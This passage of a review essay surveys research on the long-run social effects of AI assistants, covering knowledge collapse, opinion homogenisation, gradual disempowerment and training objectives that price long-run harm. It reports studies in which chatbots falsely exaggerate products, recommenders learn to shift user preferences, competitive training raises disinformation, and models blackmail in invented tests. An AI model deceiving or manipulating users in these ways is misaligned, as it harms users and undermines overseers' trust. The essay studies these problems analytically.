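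What happens next depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon$, which measures how sharply people cut back when effort pays less. If the reward for effort falls by 10%, effort falls by 10% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and by about 34% when $\varepsilon$ is 4. The model's tipping point is at 4. When the stock of shared knowledge $X$ is very small, the reward for effort is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. The effort needed to replace outdated knowledge is proportional to $X^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the need for it as $X$ falls, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing.

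Above 4, a society with plenty of shared knowledge can keep it as long as the AI is not too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, shared knowledge collapses no matter how much the society starts with. Below 4, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge. Under a further technical condition, long-run welfare in both cases rises with accuracy up to some point and then falls, though the best level of accuracy can be zero.

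The tipping point of 4 comes from the model's equations and is not a constant of human behaviour. In a variant where halving people's effort cuts their contribution to general knowledge by only about 30%, the tipping point is 8. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity, and that it probably differs between fields. For example, licensing and legal liability may lead a doctor to keep up effort that a hobbyist would drop.

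They also object that AI does add to general knowledge, as when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension, where the stock of general knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. The extension keeps the AI's contribution fixed as its advice improves. If the contribution instead grows with accuracy, as Kallel and El Louadi assume, the stock can rise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether better AI adds knowledge faster than it discourages people from adding it.

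In the model, each generation consists of identical people who are all replaced at once. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that overlapping generations would change which outcomes are stable. This seems plausible, since older people who learned without AI could keep teaching for decades, though that might only delay a decline.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats or company websites. The model's more distinctive prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. If it doesn't, even after many years of heavy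 use, the model is probably wrong about those fields.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to pool human knowledge more effectively, which always raises welfare in their model, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* finds that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. The other is a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after a period with no AI advice. No company has an incentive to make its own product worse, as Kallel and El Louadi note, and an international cap would be hard to define and enforce.

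### Remedies that conflict

A developer could not simply adopt all these remedies together. Castro and colleagues want assistants to learn more about each user so that results fit better. But advice tailored to each person discourages learning in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, and a detailed picture of a user causes the anchoring in the model of Tomašev and colleagues. Which remedy deserves priority depends on quantities that researchers could measure.

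| Model | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | How far users move back towards views they expressed months ago | People with long-term assistants adapt to change as fast as others |
| Castro and colleagues | How much people edit AI drafts, and how much new training data consists of such drafts | Variety holds up in models that learn mainly from AI-assisted work |
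| Acemoglu and colleagues | How much less people learn and share as AI advice improves | People put the effort they save into other public knowledge |

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers ask language models to play people with different ages, beliefs and backgrounds, then let them talk, instead of using equations that reduce a person to a few numbers. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) describes 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements in which language models played both the people and the assistant. The simulated people rated each statement on a five-point scale, heard other views and rated it again over seven rounds.

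In mixed groups, an assistant told to disagree moved the average rating by 0.12 points compared with discussions without an assistant. When it also had a profile of the person, it moved the rating by 0.21. A neutral assistant moved ratings by 0.07 in mixed groups and by 0.12 in groups of similar people, perhaps because it interrupted their agreement. These figures measure the size of the change, not its direction, so random variation alone would produce a number above zero.

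The three language models gave broadly similar results for which kinds of assistant had the most influence, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.96, but the correlations for individual statements were only 0.3 to 0.4. The choice of model can therefore change the answer to a specific question, such as whether an assistant would shift opinion on genetically modifying children. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on people, which is a reasonable way to use such a simulation.

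A simulated population is an especially doubtful guide to homogenisation because language models already give less varied answers than people do. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses did. A simulation could also exaggerate persuasion if models playing people are unusually receptive to text that another model wrote.

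Researchers can check some simulations against real behaviour. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists examples, including a comparison with 3,200 people across 16 identities. But *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) argues that many studies check only whether the simulated people seem plausible or match overall statistics, which can hide errors about individuals.

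Long projections are even harder to check. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation of 19,235 people over 15 steps that took about 275,000 calls to a language model. It acknowledges that "what if" experiments, the most valuable use of such systems, are difficult to validate because the alternative never happened. A simulation that correctly reproduced the past decade might still be wrong about a decade with a different assistant. A partial test would be to simulate a delayed launch, such as Change.org's in Australia, before looking at the real result. The language models would have to predate the result's publication, or they might repeat it.

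### Gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching projection is qualitative. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, for example, and governments need taxpayers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if each replacement seems sensible at the time. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe.

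Sharma and colleagues suggest how everyday reliance on assistants might contribute to gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If members of those teams let the AI make judgements that don't reflect their own values, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could drift away from what people want. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless treat gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than anything they looked for in individual conversations.

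The argument describes a mechanism but gives no probability or rate, so we can't use it to calculate how much a given amount of reliance adds to the risk. Researchers have begun to formalise parts of the argument. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one loop in it, in which an AI that can only give advice gains influence as a person comes to rely on it. But a model of one person's reliance does not show that an economy or a government would follow the same path.

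*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who are losing jobs or influence could interrupt that progress by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product while they still have the power to succeed. Supporters of these accounts could reply that some losses will be too gradual to provoke a response, or that those who benefit will resist one.

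Dependence also need not end in disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and never have a realistic way to regain it. A benefits office that can't process claims when its AI is offline depends on that AI. If the office could train enough staff within two years, and elected officials could still order it to, the loss would be serious but reversible. Projections of dependence should therefore estimate how much skill people would lose, how long recovery would take, and who would have the authority to begin it.

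## Turning a long-run effect into a training objective

Once a developer has an estimate of a long-run effect, even a rough one, training can treat it as having a price or as subject to a limit. Let $\pi$ stand for a model's overall way of responding, $R(\pi)$ for the immediate reward it earns and $L(\pi)$ for its long-run outcome compared with a counterfactual. To set a price, the developer looks for the model with the highest weighted sum

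$$R(\pi) + \lambda L(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of immediate reward worth giving up for one unit of long-run benefit. To set a limit, the developer looks for the highest immediate reward among models whose long-run harm $H(\pi)$ is no greater than some level $h$:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \le h$$

Suppose a company has three versions of a homework assistant, with these invented scores out of 100:

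| Version | Students' rating | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 90 | 60 |
| Gives a hint, then the answer | 80 | 72 |
| Gives hints only | 60 | 76 |

If $\lambda$ is 1, the totals are 150, 152 and 136, so the middle version wins. A rule that the test average must be at least 70 also selects the middle version. If a warmer tone raises the first version's rating to 95 without helping students learn more, its total becomes 155. It then wins under the weighted sum but still fails the rule.

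A weighted term in the training objective suits effects that people would reasonably trade against each other, such as a few minutes saved against slightly weaker recall. It also rewards benefits, which a limit on harm does not. A limit suits harms that no amount of convenience would justify, and cases where a developer can defend a minimum standard more easily than a particular weight.

However, a limit gives no incentive to do better than the minimum, and checking whether it is met requires precise measurement. The Turkish school experiment, for example, was not precise enough to show whether GPT Tutor kept students' losses within a limit of two exam points.

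### One reply among billions

Both forms need a long-run score for the whole model, but preference training scores one response at a time. If an assistant sends a billion replies a day, deleting one of them would not measurably change how varied a country's opinions are, even if the replies have a large effect together. The training target therefore has to be the model's overall pattern of replies.

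A developer can sometimes score a single reply by its effect on the overall pattern of replies. Suppose a share $p$ of replies to some question give answer A and the rest give answer B. The chance that two random replies differ is $2p(1-p)$, a simple measure of variety. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2(1-2p)$. When 90% of replies give A, the slope is −1.6, so another A reduces variety. When only 30% do, the slope is +0.8, so another A increases it. To encourage variety, training should therefore penalize A in the first case and reward it in the second. A reward model that receives only one prompt and one reply lacks the information to distinguish these cases, but a developer who tracks $p$ could add the right correction to each score.

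Delay creates a similar difficulty. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the time horizon grows, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Preference training can use thousands of comparisons, but a six-month trial of two assistants yields one, however many people take part. One comparison is enough to choose a version or adjust a number such as $\lambda$, but it can't show which of the thousands of replies each person received caused the difference.

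### A question with two defensible answers

Imagine a town with a budget surplus, where 60% of residents would spend it on a library and 40% would use it to cut local taxes. Each resident asks an assistant what the town should do, and raters drawn from the town prefer the reply that matches their own view. A reply recommending the library beats one recommending tax cuts in 60% of comparisons. An assistant that always recommends the library pleases 60% of people, while one that recommends it 60% of the time pleases only 52%, because $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. Training on ratings therefore favours giving the majority answer every time.

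We now assume that people who read a recommendation they disagree with have a 5% chance of adopting it. The table shows the results after everyone has asked 20 times.

| How the assistant answers | People pleased at first | Minority share after 20 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 60% | 14% |
| Samples answers 60 to 40 | 52% | 40% |
| Repeats each person's own view | 100% | 40% |

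The first policy wins every comparison between the two answers and pushes the town towards one view. Sampling keeps the shares stable, but about 2.4% of residents still change their minds in each round, and chance determines which ones. Sampling in fixed proportions also holds a population to its past views, like the outdated assistant in the model of Tomašev and colleagues. If new evidence raised support for tax cuts to 60%, the assistant would lower it by about a percentage point with each use.

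The last row shows the risk of making variety the only long-run goal. An assistant that flatters everyone fully preserves the town's disagreement and gets the highest ratings.

Presenting both answers avoids the lottery. Everyone sees the case against their own view, so any change depends on the arguments. The town might still converge, either because one case is better or because the assistant presents it better, and a developer would have to check which. Two-sided replies also take longer to read, and raters may find them less satisfying, as with the challenging conversations that Kim and colleagues studied.

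The best choice depends on the request. Presenting both sides works for a contested public question. Sampling works for a request for a wedding speech or a café name, where each person wants one good result and the harm is that everyone gets the same one. Neither works for a question with a known answer.

### Training that preserves variety

The ratings alone do not force a model to give the majority answer every time. Developers usually limit how strongly training optimises the score by adding a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, weighted by a number $\beta$. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the earlier probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its score, the ideal result of this training gives $y$ with a probability proportional to

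$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference for the library means its score is about 0.41 higher. Suppose the model originally recommended each option half the time. With $\beta = 1$, it ends up recommending the library 60% of the time, which matches the town's preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, it recommends the library 98% of the time.

A developer can't set $\beta$ to 1 for everything, because weak optimisation also preserves mistakes. If 90% of raters prefer a correct formula to a wrong one, a model that initially gave each half the time would still give the wrong one 10% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but almost never at $\beta = 0.1$.

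A more selective method scores several replies to the same prompt together. The score is their average quality plus a weight $w$ times the chance that two of them differ, and the developer applies it only to open questions. If A scores $\Delta$ higher than B, and we ignore the $\beta$ penalty, the best share of A is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{4w}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With $\Delta = 0.41$, any weight below about 0.2 changes nothing, and the model still gives A every time. A weight of 0.3 brings A down to about 84%, and a weight of 1 brings it down to 60%. A developer who tried a small bonus and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

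The bonus also rewards whatever the measure counts as different, so a model could earn it by changing its wording while repeating one idea, much as happened when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts. Counting distinct ideas or claims would make this harder, but it requires more resources. A bonus used to train one company's model also doesn't address that model's similarity to other companies' models.

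### When changing people raises the score

In the town example, the assistant that always recommends the library pleases 60% of people at first and 86% after 20 uses. Its answers are no better, but its ratings have risen because it has changed people's minds.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in simple tests and on a simulated news site. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning about its users or by making them easier to predict. Whether it learns to do the second depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. In the simple tests, basic algorithms trained only on immediate reward almost never learned to make their future task easier. An outer loop was then added that trained many copies of the system and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, so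 copies that had made their own future task easier tended to survive. On the news site, the outer loop improved accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

A company that tests several versions of an assistant for months and keeps the one with the best ratings is running a slow outer optimization loop. This process could favor versions that influence users, even if each version learned only from immediate ratings.

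Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among separate simulated populations, so that no copy benefited from the users it had changed. This brought the behaviour close to normal levels in the simple tests but failed on the news site. They point out that removing an incentive to change people is different from rewarding a system for keeping them the same. Such a reward could discourage changes of mind that come from good arguments.

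Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used the weighted-sum form instead. Their method first learns from past behaviour how users' preferences change, then predicts how a new recommender would change them. Let $r(u)$ be how well the recommended items would suit someone with preferences $u$. The training objective is the expected value of

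$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here $u_t$ is what the user wants now, $u_0$ is what the user wanted at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what the user would want after seeing random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. A system can score well on the first term by changing what users want, but then its choices tend to score badly on the other two.

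The table gives results for simulated users over ten steps, with equal weights on the three terms in the penalised version.

| Recommender | Suits present preferences | Suits original preferences | Suits preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

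Without the penalty, a longer horizon made manipulation worse, because the system had time to shift users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight but few companies would willingly accept. The simulation was designed to reward manipulation, so it does not show how often real recommenders have this incentive.

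Standard reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) puts the problem in a general form by letting the reward function depend on a person's current values, which the AI's actions can alter. The same event may then count as good by the person's old values and bad by the new ones. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in this setting. One cautious answer is to allow only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to hold. *Constructive Alignment* points out that following this rule would probably often mean doing nothing.

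*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits instead. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, and let $\Delta(t)$ be the distance between their expected values under the AI and under a baseline. The limits are

$$\sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

The paper describes the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any moment. The difference matters for small, repeated pulls. In the earlier opinion example, someone who starts at +2 is 0.2 from the baseline after one use, 0.38 after two and 1.3 after ten. A limit of 0.25 on distance would stop the assistant at the second use, while the same limit on each move would never stop it. Developers would also need to apply the limits to individuals, because the population's average opinion in that example never moves.

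Choosing the baseline is harder. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational assistant with a human tutor, since a student who learned nothing would be a poor standard. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention may protect existing addiction or prejudice. Other proposed limits would stop an assistant from increasing factual errors that shape people's preferences, or from producing a course of events that people later reject. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure $\theta_t$, which nobody can observe directly.

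### Judging advice after its consequences

Another approach still has a rater compare two responses, but changes when the rater does so. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants this way. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the product details. In ordinary preference training, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

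In the alternative, hindsight simulation, a simulated customer acts on the advice, and a second model simulates what happens next. The rater sees whether the purchase met the customer's needs before comparing the two conversations. The chatbot can raise a customer's hopes, but it can't influence the simulated outcome, so exaggeration no longer improves its ratings. A large language model acted as both rater and simulator, and the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice.

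They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary ratings would miss the difference. Although the models trained only on shopping conversations, hindsight training also slightly reduced sycophancy on a separate test, from 0.685 to 0.667, while ordinary training raised it to 0.700.

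This is the best evidence so far that training can take later consequences into account, but the consequences were simple. A television either has 8K resolution or does not, the buyer finds out at once, and nobody else is affected. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events would need other forms of simulation.

A simulator's mistakes matter more when the outcome is a student's skill or a country's politics. They can train the assistant in the wrong direction, even though they give it no reason to deceive anyone. If a simulator underestimated how much students learn from struggling with a problem, hindsight training would steadily favour giving them the answer. Predicting next week's test results from a tutoring session may be feasible because a developer can check the predictions against real students every week, but predictions about a loss of variety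 over ten years can't be checked this way.

### The closest working precedent

Researchers have already put a societal goal into the ranking of social media feeds. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) adapts a political science survey measure of eight attitudes that threaten democracy, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers turned the measure into instructions for human coders, then into prompts for GPT-4, which scored each post on all eight attitudes. A feed could then rank high-scoring posts lower.

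They tested the human labels before automating the scoring. Among 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans, a feed that moved such posts down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement. Replacing the posts reduced it by 0.20. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with those of human coders, and when GPT-4 did the scoring in a further experiment with 558 people, hostility again fell by 0.25. Participants did not see the new feeds as a threat to free speech, a common objection to such ranking.

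These participants read a prepared feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people's own X feeds. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A browser extension reordered the posts before participants saw them, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. After three days with no changes, some of the 1,256 participants saw fewer posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes for a week, and others saw more. Each group had its own control group.

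Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so they could not tell how long the changes would last. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the final survey.

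The experiment found no significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they liked or shared posts. It was too small to rule out modest drops in engagement that would matter to a company. The participants were also partisans who used the website rather than the phone app during the 2024 election campaign, and their feeds already contained some politics.

The choice of target seems to have mattered. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 tested broader changes, such as showing posts in chronological order, and found no effect on polarisation.

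The method gets around the credit problem by splitting it in two. The classifier scores every post immediately, and a separate randomised experiment tests whether acting on those scores changes people. The developer of an assistant could do the same by scoring replies to students on whether they leave the student something to work out, training on that score, and then testing whether students do better when working without the assistant.

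Training differs from ranking a feed because it changes the writer instead of choosing among posts that other people have written. An assistant optimised against such a score may learn to leave the user a trivial last step that satisfies the classifier but teaches nothing. People who post on X had no reason to adapt to a week-long experiment, but if the company adopted the ranking, some would also learn to get around the classifier by expressing the same hostility in words it misses.

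### Proxies and late evidence

Long-term studies could supply other proxies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires about well-being, values, attachment and confidence in one's own abilities, and eventually including such measures in training. They want researchers to treat the model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, which requires records that link conversations to later outcomes.

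A proxy needs a known relationship with the outcome it replaces. Suppose people in a year-long study take a test without AI after one month and again at the end, and each 10-point fall in the one-month score is associated with a 6-point fall in the final score. If a new assistant lowers the one-month score by 5 points, the developer would predict a 3-point fall after a year. This prediction fails if the new assistant affects people in a way the early test doesn't measure, or if training improves only the early score, for example by drilling students on the kind of question the test contains.

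Questionnaires are even easier to game. An assistant trained to raise people's confidence in their abilities could do so by praising them, and students who used GPT Tutor were overconfident even though it wasn't trained for that. A developer can reduce this risk by training on one measure and checking the result with another that isn't used in training, preferably a test of what people can do. If the two measures begin to diverge, the developer should stop optimising the first.

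The evidence may also arrive too late. Denton and colleagues observe that findings about long-term effects generally emerge after a model has been developed and rarely influence its objectives, training data or evaluations. By the time a two-year study ends, the company may have replaced the model several times. Findings about a behaviour stay useful for longer than findings about a particular version. For example, a finding that students who got answers before trying the problem did worse a year later would remain useful for the next model, as long as a short trial confirmed that the behaviour still had its early effects. A company could also keep one behaviour constant for a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users while it updates everything else.

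Denton and colleagues argue that developers should balance several objectives over different periods instead of replacing immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare. This makes sense partly because the long-run estimates are uncertain. A developer could give a new proxy a small weight at first and increase it as evidence accumulates, but a small weight may have no effect, as with the variety bonus.

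### Competition for audiences

A developer who solved all these problems might still lose customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between pairs of these texts. Training then reinforced the winning texts. In one method, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text.

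With that method, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

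The experiment shows that training for an audience's approval often causes the harm, but not that competition between companies does. *RLHS* found the same problem in shopping advice. Competition explains why a company might still train this way, because one that refuses may lose sales while the public bears much of the harm. El and Zou call for stronger governance and for incentives that make companies bear the consequences of that harm.

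Anderson and colleagues propose that a company offer at least one widely available mode that it optimises for long-term well-being, which it can do alone. Users would opt in to this mode and could tell the assistant to carry out a task, think it through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule the assistant. This avoids imposing one view of a good life on everyone, and the company would not have to build its whole product around an untested objective.

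But the people who most need such a mode may not choose it, because many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering chatbot. An optional mode also does little about effects that depend on everyone's use. If 10% of a town's residents chose an assistant that presented both sides of the budget question, the other 90% would still get the majority answer every time. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harm to others and the loss of shared facts, but these would have to apply to the default mode to protect the town's variety of opinion. A limit that applied to every company would also remove the commercial advantage of ignoring it.

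## Writing societal effects into rules, and deciding who sets them

A developer can discourage dependence or protect variety without quantifying either, by writing down how its assistant should behave and using that text in training. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such documents, so outsiders can see the companies' aims and object to them.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published on 21 January 2026, describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, and because training a model in a narrow habit can change it more broadly. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn to prioritise protecting itself over helping the person.

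OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is closer to a rulebook, with examples of replies that follow or break each rule. OpenAI added a rule about users' ties to other people in the version of 27 October 2025, and updated the document again on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. For those two updates, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities, but mention no change to the general rules on persuasion, balance or emotional reliance.

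### How the two documents differ

| | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | Claude should foster independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions | The assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and should help them make decisions instead of deciding for them |
| Dependence | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | The assistant may not form a relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human contact |
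| Variety of views | Claude should favour approaches that do not lead to "a homogenization of views" | The assistant should describe significant views fairly, in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them |
| Influence at scale | Nudging many people at once could have an outsized effect on society | OpenAI will not allow the use of its models for manipulation at scale |

Anthropic's test for reliance depends on what the person wants. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just provide the code. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

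This respects people's choices but is hard to apply to a slow loss of skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, some of the programmers who learned little and some who learned a lot had asked the assistant to write all the code. People also often don't notice that they have learned less. Someone who never mentions wanting to keep a skill may therefore get no help keeping it.

Anthropic also accepts that people can depend on AI for information in a healthy way, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. Researchers could test whether it does by giving people an assistant that is much less accurate on one subject than on others and seeing whether they learn to check its answers on that subject.

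OpenAI's rules on presenting a variety of views focus on balance within each reply. Its example answer to a question about raising taxes on the wealthy gives arguments for it based on revenue and fairness, and arguments against it based on investment and capital flight. This balance helps each reader, but if everyone who asks gets the same few arguments, people may hear less of the others. Giving views space in proportion to their acceptance may also favour whatever most people already think, which matters more for policy questions than for factual ones.

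OpenAI also gives its rules different levels of authority. The rule on real-world ties is at the highest level, called root, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override. The rule on objectivity is at a lower level, so a business can, for example, have the assistant argue against affirmative action, and its users may not know. Anthropic likewise lets businesses turn off balanced answers for purposes such as debate practice.

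Anthropic gives Claude seven absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. They cover acts such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties or to seize illegitimate power. Dependence and homogenisation are not among them, so Claude has to weigh these effects against the benefits of helping. The passages on these effects are more like a weighted term in a training objective than a limit on it, but nobody has stated how much weight they should get.

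OpenAI's root rule on political persuasion forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows a persuasive speech for a general audience. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. In the approved reply, the assistant offers relevant information and general arguments but declines to tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that tailoring it would let anyone get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

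The rule may prevent people from exploiting someone's fears. It would probably do less to reduce persuasion overall, because tailoring added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Treating a reply as a policy

Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic describes Claude's decisions as "more like *policies* than individual choices" and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most senders are probably curious or want to stay safe. The information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from the reply, so Claude can explain which chemicals not to combine and why. A request for detailed instructions for making the gas calls for more caution, because the information requested is more clearly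 harmful.

The same reasoning helps with an example request in OpenAI's Model Spec. A user is no longer sure they like their partner and asks whether to break up. The Spec's example of a bad reply is a confident yes, while its good reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when their feelings began to change.

Suppose 1,000 people send this message, of whom 300 would be better off leaving and 700 staying. Suppose also that one in ten does whatever the assistant recommends.

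| Reply to everyone | Follow good advice | Follow bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, leave" | 30 | 70 |
| "No, stay" | 70 | 30 |

Counting people favours "no", but some of the 30 who wrongly stay may have violent partners, and harm to them could outweigh the other 70 people's gains. Asking what has changed can work better than either answer because it helps distinguish the 300 from the 700. An assistant with a fixed answer can harm many more relationships than a friend who gives bad advice, because it repeats its mistake with everyone whose circumstances make that answer wrong.

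Anthropic's exercise draws attention to differences between the senders, but cumulative effects also depend on how the replies compare with one another. The wedding speeches, for example, were each excellent but nearly the same. A model answering one person cannot see its replies to the others, but its developer can.

The other problem arises when one person sends similar messages 1,000 times over three years, rather than 1,000 people each sending one. A comforting reply may be right each time, yet the person may gradually stop turning to friends. An assistant could detect this only with a record of earlier conversations, which would require keeping intimate information about the person for years.

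Developers can also replace some of the imagined numbers with measured ones. If surveys showed that a third of the people who ask for a certain kind of code are trying to learn, a brief offer to explain it might be worth including in every reply. If only one in a thousand were learning, the offer would mostly be a nuisance.

### Whether written principles change behaviour

A published principle may have little effect on what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

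In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on how to teach such principles. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, they measured how often models misbehaved in invented situations, for instance by blackmailing someone. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the models' results on a separate automated assessment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general.

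Other training carried over to situations that looked quite different. Good documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, cut misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level. Conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma also helped. The researchers found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. They suspect the advice conversations worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

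This is good evidence that training on written principles can change what a model does, but much weaker evidence that the passages on reliance and homogenisation work. Blackmail is conspicuous, so an evaluator can identify it in a single conversation. But whether a student needs a hint or an answer depends on facts that may not be in the conversation, and an evaluator cannot detect a loss of variety from a single reply.

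Training that works only on cases similar to its examples would be a particular problem when trying to reduce dependence, because people rely on assistants for so many kinds of work. A model that has learned to give schoolchildren hints in mathematics might still do all the work for a trainee accountant who needs to learn the job. A developer could check for this by training on some subjects and testing on others, with learners of different ages.

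### Tests of support for users' agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built a test for this purpose, *HumanAgencyBench*. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models wrote the simulated users' messages and scored the replies.

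The assistants gave low to moderate support for agency, and the results varied considerably between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, a weakness that a single total score would have hidden. The results are from before the January 2026 constitution, so they don't show whether it helped.

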